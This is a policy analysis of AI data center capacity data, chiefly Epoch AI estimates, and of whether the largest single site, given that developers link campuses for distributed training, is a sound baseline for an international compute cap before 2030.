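Microsoft's Atlanta site doubled its computing capacity in June 2026 to 0.77 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026) projects no further growth. Two more buildings are under construction on the campus, but Epoch AI does not know whether Microsoft will use them. Atlanta alone might suggest that Microsoft stopped enlarging its sites once it could link them.

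Microsoft's Wisconsin campus suggests that developers that link their campuses don't build smaller ones. Microsoft announced the campus's link to Atlanta in November 2025, and by May 2026 it had replaced its layout for the northern part of the campus with a new one for nine buildings. Microsoft could have shrunk the campus when it changed the layout, but it kept the planned size roughly the same. In late 2025, Epoch AI expected the campus to reach about 5 million H100-equivalents, and it now projects 4.5 million.

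Microsoft is also adding two buildings in Abilene, Texas, which Epoch AI projected at 1.5 million in June and 1.7 million in September. They are next to the site that Oracle runs for OpenAI and share its street address, but Epoch AI counts them separately because the chips have different owners. If the Microsoft and Oracle sites were counted as one property, it would hold 2.7 million in November 2027, more than Cedar Rapids, and be the largest site in the world.

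### How far the comparison can be trusted

**The comparison covers only six developers.** If we picked two of them at random, there would be a one-in-five chance that both were among the three with the largest planned sites. The ranking also depends on how size is measured. By power, Wisconsin comes first with 2,263 MW, followed by New Carlisle with 1,925 MW, New Mexico with 1,750 MW and Colossus 2 with 1,531 MW. Meta's largest site would have about 1,100 MW in 2028, and Google's 1,006 MW. The two developers that link their campuses rank first and last by this measure, so the comparison gives no reason to think that linking makes developers build larger sites. But linking has not stopped either of them from planning sites several times larger than the ones they have.

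**Some of the plans are old.** Microsoft began clearing land in Wisconsin in July 2023, before Google first reported training Gemini in several data centers. Cleanview, which tracks data center projects, reports that the developer Crusoe filed for a tax reduction at Goodnight in August 2024, with building designs that matched OpenAI's Stargate project. Google confirmed its partnership with Crusoe to Cleanview, but didn't announce its investment until November 2025. Goodnight's size may therefore reflect Crusoe's standard design more than any decision by Google about linking. The redesign in Wisconsin is better evidence because it is recent.

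**Large sites do more than train models.** Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half its computing in 2025 to serve users and the other half for research and development. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Google's chips also serve cloud customers and other Google products. These other uses matter most for Goodnight, where Epoch AI expects Nvidia chips. Google has trained Gemini on its own TPUs, so it may intend to rent out much of the site. If so, Goodnight's size is weak evidence of how large a site Google wants for training.

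A site's owner may not be its user either. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, but Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all of its capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). Anthropic therefore depends on more sites than the table's Amazon row shows.

**The data are incomplete and change often.** Epoch AI's June dataset covered 26 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. By September it covered 44 percent, but none of the added sites is among the five largest today. Missing sites are therefore more likely to affect the number of campuses per developer than the size of the largest campus.

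Epoch AI's revisions are a bigger problem. It first estimated Prometheus at 0.76 million for May 2026 and later lowered that to 0.60 million. On the lower estimate, New Carlisle would have kept the record until Colossus 2 took it. On 27 November, Prometheus was missing from Epoch AI's list of the five largest sites, and three days later it was fourth, with 0.77 million. A difference of 20 or 30 percent between two developers therefore means little, but Wisconsin's planned tenfold growth is much larger than these errors.

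### Why the record falls behind its trend in 2027

The record is still on its trend but will probably fall below it next year. Epoch AI's notes on individual sites show why several large increases are coming later, or are smaller, than it expected.

| Site | Change in Epoch AI's forecast | Apparent reason |
|---|---|---|
| Goodnight, first building | From June to December 2026 | Construction is behind the date in a state filing |
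| Pryor, second building | From May to September 2026 | Cooling towers were missing |
| New Carlisle, 0.82 million | From June to October 2026 | Cooling units were unfinished |
| Cedar Rapids in November 2027 | From 3.5 to 2.3 million | Fewer of the newest chips |
| Hyperion, first phase | From January 2028 to late 2028 | Power stations are not ready |
| Fairwater Wisconsin, complete | From September 2027 to May 2028 | New layout for nine buildings |

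None of these reasons involves linking. At most, one could argue that Microsoft could build more slowly in Wisconsin because it had Atlanta. The Wisconsin delay might grow, since WisBusiness reported that Microsoft expects to open its second data center there in 2028, while Epoch AI's estimate is February 2027.

However, a list of delays cannot rule out linking as a cause. A developer that decides to spread its chips over several campuses never starts the larger site, so that site cannot appear on the list. To find such decisions, we have to look at which projects developers started.

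Developers have started many large campuses. To open in 2027, a site usually has to break ground by 2025 or early 2026. Between December 2024 and January 2026, crews began clearing land for nine campuses that Epoch AI projects will reach 2 to 5 million H100-equivalents each, including Hyperion, Cedar Rapids, Goodnight and six sites for OpenAI. Each would be larger than Colossus 2 is now. Growth therefore slows in 2027 mainly because these campuses take a long time to finish, and there is little sign that developers had lost interest in large sites.

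The largest site's share of all tracked capacity supports the same conclusion. If developers were replacing large sites with networks of smaller ones, that share should fall. In Globaia's copy of the data, it rose from about 6 percent in September 2024 to 8 percent in September 2026. With the later cuts to Cedar Rapids and Hyperion, it would still be about 8 percent at the end of 2028. Measured by power, it would slip from 7.1 to 6.5 percent. The projected shares are probably too high, because Epoch AI adds sites only once construction has begun, and smaller sites can start construction later and still open by 2028.

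A shortage of money could also hold back the largest sites. Hyperion is expected to cost more than $200 billion, and Meta has financed it with a $27 billion deal that keeps the debt off its balance sheet, according to The Next Web's *Meta's $200 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana*. In June 2026, Epoch AI estimated that investment by five large technology companies would soon exceed the cash from their operations. But spending has not slowed. Arnold (2026), in *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed*, expects 14 large data center operators to invest nearly $750 billion in 2026, up from less than $450 billion in 2025. Epoch AI also concluded, in a study of Anthropic's expansion, that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

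### How to recognise linking as the cause

If linking campuses causes a slowdown, a developer's total capacity should keep growing while its largest site stalls, and its training runs should span several sites. The first two signs are not enough to show that linking is the cause, because they can also appear when the largest site is between two phases of construction. Amazon's largest site, New Carlisle, is projected to stay at 0.82 million from October 2026 to March 2028. Over the first 11 of those 17 months, Amazon's three tracked sites would grow from about 1.5 to 2.0 million in total. But Amazon has already cleared land at New Carlisle for 14 more buildings, which are due to double the site's capacity.

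Other causes can produce a similar pattern, so it helps to know what else each would do.

| Cause | Developer's total capacity | What to look for at the largest site |
|---|---|---|
| Linking | Keeps growing | Land and power that the developer could use but does not |
| Power shortage | Can grow elsewhere | Finished buildings waiting for turbines or a grid connection |
| Chip shortage | Slows at most sites | Buildings with power but few chips running |
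| Construction delays | Catches up later | Missed completion dates, with work continuing |
| Lack of finance | Slows at most sites | Work stops, or the developer cancels later phases |
| Local opposition | Can grow elsewhere | Refused permits or a local ban |

A power shortage is the hardest cause to distinguish from linking, because in both cases the developer puts its next chips somewhere else. The difference is whether it could have put them at its largest site. Hyperion is clearly short of power, since its buildings are nearly ready and its power stations are still to come. A developer can avoid a shortage by generating power on site, as planned at Goodnight, where four of the six buildings will use the grid and the other two will run entirely on gas turbines at the site. Cleanview reports that Crusoe applied in January 2026 to build a 933 MW gas plant there.

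Outsiders can check some of these signs from the air. At Pryor, drone images of spinning fans confirmed that the new building was running. At Alibaba's Zhangbei site in China, snow in the fan openings of some cooling units suggested that those units were off, since warm air from running units would have melted the snow. Outsiders can use images like these to tell a building in use from one waiting for chips or power.

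They cannot show whether chips at two sites are training the same model, so outsiders depend on developers to disclose that. Unused room at a site is easier to see, but it can have other explanations. For example, OpenAI withdrew from an expansion at Abilene while its partners went on building larger sites elsewhere. This would count as replacement only if OpenAI could have had the extra power at Abilene on time and chose to link other campuses instead. OpenAI was also not choosing small sites, because one of the alternatives, in nearby Shackelford County, is projected at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, more than four times the size of Abilene today.

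## Will the largest site still be the right baseline for a cap before 2030?

Even the developers that link their campuses are making them larger, so the record site will probably be several times its present size by 2030. Whether it is a good baseline for a cap depends on how the drafters use it. Every cap has a level, which is the number that nobody may exceed, and a unit, which is the thing the number applies to. The record site can supply either one:

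- **Level.** A treaty could set its limit at 1.1 million H100-equivalents because the largest site had that capacity when the parties signed.
- **Unit.** A treaty could apply its limit to each site separately, wherever the number came from.

The level of a cap and the unit it applies to can be chosen independently. A treaty could set the level at the capacity of the largest single site but apply it to the combined capacity of any group of linked sites. A law could instead limit each site to 100 megawatts, a level not based on the largest site.

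### How linking affects the level

If linking stopped the record site from growing, a cap based on a forecast of its size would be too high. There is little sign of this so far, and the wide range of the forecasts and how quickly they change are larger problems. Estimates of the record at the end of 2029 range from 5 million H100-equivalents, if Hyperion holds it with its projected capacity, to 57 million on the fitted trend. Even near-term forecasts change quickly. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected a record of 3.7 million at the start of 2028, so a cap at half the projected record would have been 1.85 million. Cedar Rapids, the likely record holder in late 2027, is now projected at 2.3 million, which would put the cap at 1.15 million. That is a drop of more than a third in five months, for reasons unrelated to linking.

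Drafters can avoid this by using the measured size of the largest site on a fixed date. That figure is usually accurate to within a factor of 1.3, and developers can't change it later.

Linking can still change what the number means, because drafters choose a level for the training it would allow. Suppose they want to halve the speed of the fastest possible training run. If every run has to fit on one site, the right level is half the record. But suppose the fastest run could use a linked group with 20 percent more computing than the record site. Holding such groups to half the record would then cut the top speed by 58 percent, not 50. The size of the error depends on the ratio

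r = capacity of the largest linked group / capacity of the record site

As long as r is close to 1, the record site is a good source for the level.

### How linking affects the unit

Linking campuses affects the choice of unit for a cap more than the choice of level. A cap on each site doesn't restrict how many sites can work on one model, so a linked cluster can exceed the cap. Lowering the cap would shrink each campus, but it would still apply to individual sites rather than to the cluster.

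### The Fairwater pair and four Google campuses

In Epoch AI's June 2026 data, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta had 0.74 million H100-equivalents, and the Fairwater site linked to it in Wisconsin had 0.45 million. Their combined 1.19 million was 7 percent more than the 1.11 million at Colossus 2, the largest single site in July. A per-site cap of 1.11 million would not have restricted either Fairwater site, even though together they exceeded it.

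Whether the pair could have trained a model faster than Colossus 2 depends on how much computing power would have been lost by training over the link. With a loss of 4 percent, as in Nvidia's test, the two sites would have been worth 1.14 million H100-equivalents on one site, but only 0.95 million with a loss of 20 percent. The 7 percent difference between the pair and Colossus 2 is also smaller than the likely error in Epoch AI's estimates, and nobody has publicly identified a model trained on both sites.

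Google has four campuses close together in Nebraska and Iowa. In the same data, Council Bluffs had 0.16 million, Omaha 0.14 million, Lincoln 0.13 million and Papillion 0.08 million, for a total of 0.51 million. The newsletter Data Center Richness calls the Omaha and Council Bluffs campuses a "cluster" in a passage on training across campuses, but no source shows that Google has used all four as one training cluster. The total is therefore only what Google could have combined.

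Epoch AI has since raised its estimates for all four. The newer figures, in its *Google Omaha*, *Google Council Bluffs (East)*, *Google Lincoln* and *Google Papillion* (all 2026), add up to 0.84 million. The table compares both groups with a very large single site, in millions of H100-equivalents. The last column assumes that Council Bluffs and Papillion do not grow.

| | June 2026 data | Latest estimates | Mid-2028 projection |
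|---|---|---|---|
| Single site for comparison | 1.11 (Colossus 2) | 1.48 (Colossus 2) | 4.5 (Fairwater Wisconsin) |
| Fairwater Atlanta and Wisconsin | 1.19 | 1.22 | 5.3 |
| Pair as a share of the single site | 107% | 82% | 117% |
| Four Google campuses | 0.51 | 0.84 | 2.0 |
| Campuses as a share of the single site | 46% | 57% | 45% |

For the Fairwater pair, r stays within 20 percent of 1 throughout. In 2028, Wisconsin alone would have 85 percent of the pair's capacity, so adding Atlanta makes little difference. The ratio would rise if Microsoft linked more large sites. It plans to add other sites to the network but has not said whether they include its two buildings in Abilene. Adding Abilene's projected 1.7 million would bring the group to 7.0 million, about one and a half times Wisconsin's capacity. An error of that size in a cap's level would be serious, though much smaller than the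 elevenfold range of forecasts for the end of 2029.

The Google figures also show that adding up several sites can be less reliable than measuring one. Independent errors in the site estimates would partly cancel out, but the estimates for all four campuses rose. One reason is that a third building opened at Omaha. Another may be that Epoch AI makes similar assumptions about Google's chips at each campus, in which case one wrong assumption would affect the whole total.

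### What speaks for the site

Sites of this size are hard to hide, whether or not a network connects them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they write that physical footprint and power draw reveal a data center with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think intelligence services could probably find data centers with as few as 10,000, are unsure about 1,000, and expect that clusters of fewer than 100 chips could be quite difficult to find.

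By this standard, linking would not hide a record-size cluster. The 23 sites in Epoch AI's 10 GW example would average about 400,000 H100-equivalents each, and even the smallest would have more than 250,000. Inspectors could find all of them but would have more trouble finding out which were training the same model.

There is a precedent for limiting a ban to what inspectors can detect. Scher and colleagues point out that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because they were difficult to detect.

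The size of the largest site also remains an upper bound on how much computing can be tightly connected. If a future training method needed constant communication between all its chips, as tensor parallelism does, a cap on each site would again limit the whole run. The bound is loose, however, because a site can contain several separate networks.

Finally, most record sites are not known to be part of a larger cluster. Six sites have held the record since August 2024. Epoch AI lists one of them, Fairwater Atlanta, with Fairwater Wisconsin under a project called "Microsoft AI WAN". Another, Papillion, may be linked to Google's other campuses nearby. For the other four, New Carlisle, Prometheus, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, there seems to be no public report of a training run shared with another site. This is only weak evidence that these four don't share training runs, because developers rarely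 disclose where they train their models.

### What speaks against it

Epoch AI warns that the largest data center may not be the largest training cluster. So far, the record site has probably been larger than the largest training run needed. Linking campuses pushes the mismatch the other way, because one run can then use more computing power than any single site has. A cap set at the size of the record site could therefore go from being looser than its drafters intended to missing the largest run altogether.

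*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of ways to regulate AI through its chips, calls the assumption that regulators can see large training clusters "increasingly fragile" and warns that frontier training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade. The review describes Mueller's argument as the strongest sceptical position in the literature. Mueller sees AI computing as "just distributed computing", so governing it would require total control over the world's computing infrastructure, which he thinks is unrealistic at best.

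How much this matters for a cap before 2030 depends on who is doing the training. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two arrangements that policy debates often confuse:

- In **distributed training**, one organisation coordinates a run across several distant sites. They give GPT-4.5 as an example.
- In **decentralised training**, many parties contribute chips, and no central organisation is in charge. Their example is INTELLECT-1, which the startup Prime Intellect trained with contributors on several continents.

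Decentralised training is the harder case for regulators, because there may be nobody they can order to stop. But Kryś and colleagues reported in 2025 that the largest models trained this way had only about 10 billion parameters and scored worse than other models of similar size. They expect the largest companies to keep their lead, because methods that need less communication do not reduce the computing needed, and those companies can adopt any improvement themselves.

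Training across linked campuses of record size is distributed training. Microsoft and Google each own or rent their buildings, employ the engineers and schedule the runs, so a law can hold each company responsible for all its sites together. Mueller's argument is therefore stronger against limits on small clusters in the 2030s than against a limit on the few companies that can build million-chip clusters before 2030.

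### How existing texts define a cluster

The United States has already tried to define a cluster in law. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report large computing clusters to the government. It defined these as machines in a single data center, connected at more than 100 gigabits per second, that could together perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. About 50,000 H100s can reach that speed at 8-bit precision.

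In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to implement the order (Federal Register, 2024). It kept the threshold of 10²⁰ operations but raised the required link speed to 300 gigabits per second (Mayer Brown, 2024). It also dropped the condition that the machines be in a single data center and defined a cluster as a set of machines "transitively connected" by fast networking. If A has a fast link to B and B has one to C, all three belong to the same cluster, even without a direct link between A and C.

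Read literally, the rule would make the Fairwater sites one cluster, because Microsoft's AI WAN has more than a thousand times the required bandwidth. But the rule refers to "data center networking", which could mean only the network inside a data center. The department never settled whether a fibre link from Georgia to Wisconsin counts, because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule was final.

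The definition in MIRI's draft treaty is broader. Chips form a networked cluster if they meet any one of three conditions:

1. They are physically in the same place.
2. The combined bandwidth between their servers is more than 25 gigabits per second.
3. They are networked to perform workloads together.

The Fairwater sites would easily meet the second condition. Google's training run across four US regions used links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, but it would meet the third condition because the chips were training one model together. That condition depends on what the chips do, so it still applies when training methods need less bandwidth.

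The draft caps the size of training runs, not of these clusters. Any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility, where inspectors could monitor it. Countries would also have to avoid spreading their chips over too many places to monitor, and could be told to move them into fewer. Training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, and those above 10²² would need approval. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses. They based the 10²⁴ limit on existing models, not on data centers, and it is about a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model.

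Other laws also base their thresholds on training runs. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶, the same threshold the US reporting rule would have used. These thresholds trigger extra duties for developers, such as reporting, but do not forbid larger runs. They are also very small compared with the capacity of a record site. At 40 percent of its peak speed, Colossus 2 could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a day and 10²⁴ in a quarter of an hour.

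None of these texts uses the single site as its only unit. The executive order came closest, but the rule meant to implement it dropped the single-site condition within a year.

### Four other baselines

A cap could instead be based on the capacity of linked sites, the bandwidth between them, a developer's total capacity, or the compute used in each training run. The choice can change which developers the cap affects. The table uses Epoch AI's June 2026 data, in millions of H100-equivalents.

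| Measure | SpaceXAI | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest site | 1.11 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| Sites known to be linked | None reported | 1.19 | Not disclosed |
| All tracked sites | 1.39 | 1.66 | 1.85 |

SpaceXAI's largest site has more than three times the capacity of Google's, but Google's total tracked capacity is a third higher than SpaceXAI's. Google's figures include new buildings at Pryor and Goodnight that Epoch AI later found to be behind schedule. Without them, Google's largest site would have had a capacity of 0.22 million, and its total would have been about 1.45 million. With or without those buildings, a limit of 1 million would affect only SpaceXAI if it applied to each site, SpaceXAI and Microsoft if it applied to linked groups of sites, and all three companies if it applied to totals.

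**The capacity of linked sites** is the closest substitute for the largest site as a baseline. It measures how much computing a developer could use for one training run, and estimating it starts with the same counts of buildings, cooling units and chips. But inspectors also need to know which sites to add together, which satellite images cannot show. MIRI's draft treaty would address this by requiring each country to submit a register of its clusters, listing the chips, their locations and the connections between them, and to update it every 90 days.

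The total depends heavily on which sites are on that list. Microsoft's AI WAN also connects older AI supercomputers. If these include its Goodyear and Project Osmium sites, the linked capacity in June 2026 was 1.55 million instead of 1.19 million. The largest run can also be smaller than this measure suggests, because Microsoft may use the network mainly as a pool of sites that each do their own work.

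**Link bandwidth** measures how easily sites can work together. Inspectors could check it by examining the fibres and the equipment at each end, but not from the air. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists networking restrictions among the proposed responses to distributed training. But no single speed separates linked training from other uses. The 300 gigabits per second in the US proposal is less than half of what one GPU at a Fairwater site can send, so ordinary connections between a cloud company's data centers could easily exceed it. Yet Google trained a model over much slower links. Kryś and colleagues also expect some types of connection to matter less as training methods improve. For export controls, they suggest looking at the networking equipment inside servers and the speed of the chips' memory. Bandwidth can help decide which sites to count together, but not how high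 to set a cap, because it does not measure computing.

Using **a developer's total capacity** as the baseline avoids having to decide which sites are linked. Arms control has often limited totals. The 1991 START treaty, for instance, allowed the United States and the Soviet Union 6,000 deployed nuclear warheads each. For AI chips, the totals are less certain than the size of the record site. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that Epoch AI based its world total on financial reports and analysts' estimates because companies often do not publish exact sales. By June, Epoch AI's figure for chips sold through 2025 was 20.2 million H100 equivalents, up from 15 million. Sales late in the year may explain some of the increase, but an increase of a third is larger than Epoch AI's usual error for a record site.

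A government could get better figures by requiring companies to report their chips, but it would still have to decide whether to count chips toward the company that owns them or the one that uses them. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, for example, but Anthropic uses it. A limit on total computing would also restrict serving users, which took about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025. A developer with many customers could therefore reach the limit without doing a very large training run.

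**The computing used per training run** is the best match for what most drafters want to limit. It is the total number of operations in a run, wherever the chips are, so a run split 60/40 between Atlanta and Wisconsin has the same total as if one site had performed it all. A limit on this total also covers slow runs on small clusters, which a limit on capacity does not. At 40 percent of peak speed, about 16,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days.

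A cap on training operations is hard to check because outsiders can't see how many operations went into a model. Under MIRI's draft, developers would hand over the training code and data before any run above 10²² operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then have to approve the run in writing. A government could ask for less from companies it trusts, but rival countries would probably want checks this intrusive.

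Chips that report their own use could eventually replace some of these inspections. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure versions would take two to five years to develop, and they thought it still applied in late 2025. They hope adding secure reporting to existing chips would take another one or two years. Remote checks would then be ready between late 2028 and late 2032, possibly too late for a cap that has to work before 2030.

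A fixed limit on operations becomes looser over time because better training methods let developers get more capable models from the same number of operations. Every other measure of computing has the same weakness. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They therefore set their threshold low and let the treaty's technical body change it.

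### Using the site for the level but not the unit

For a cap that has to work before 2030, drafters could set the limit at the size of the largest single site and apply it to each group of linked sites. In July 2026, that limit would have been 1.11 million H100-equivalents, the estimated size of Colossus 2, and the Fairwater pair would have exceeded it by 7 percent. Both estimates are uncertain enough that an inspector could not have told from satellite images alone whether Colossus 2 or the Fairwater pair was larger. The parties would have needed declared chip counts, or a limit perhaps 30 percent above the measured record.

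Such a cap would require more disclosure than a limit on each site, but less than a limit on training runs. Inspectors would need to know how many chips each campus has and which campuses a developer can use together, but not what the developer is training. A developer that uses its network only as a shared pool would object that its sites never work on the same model. The drafters could accept this overcount, or exempt developers that let inspectors check how they use the network.
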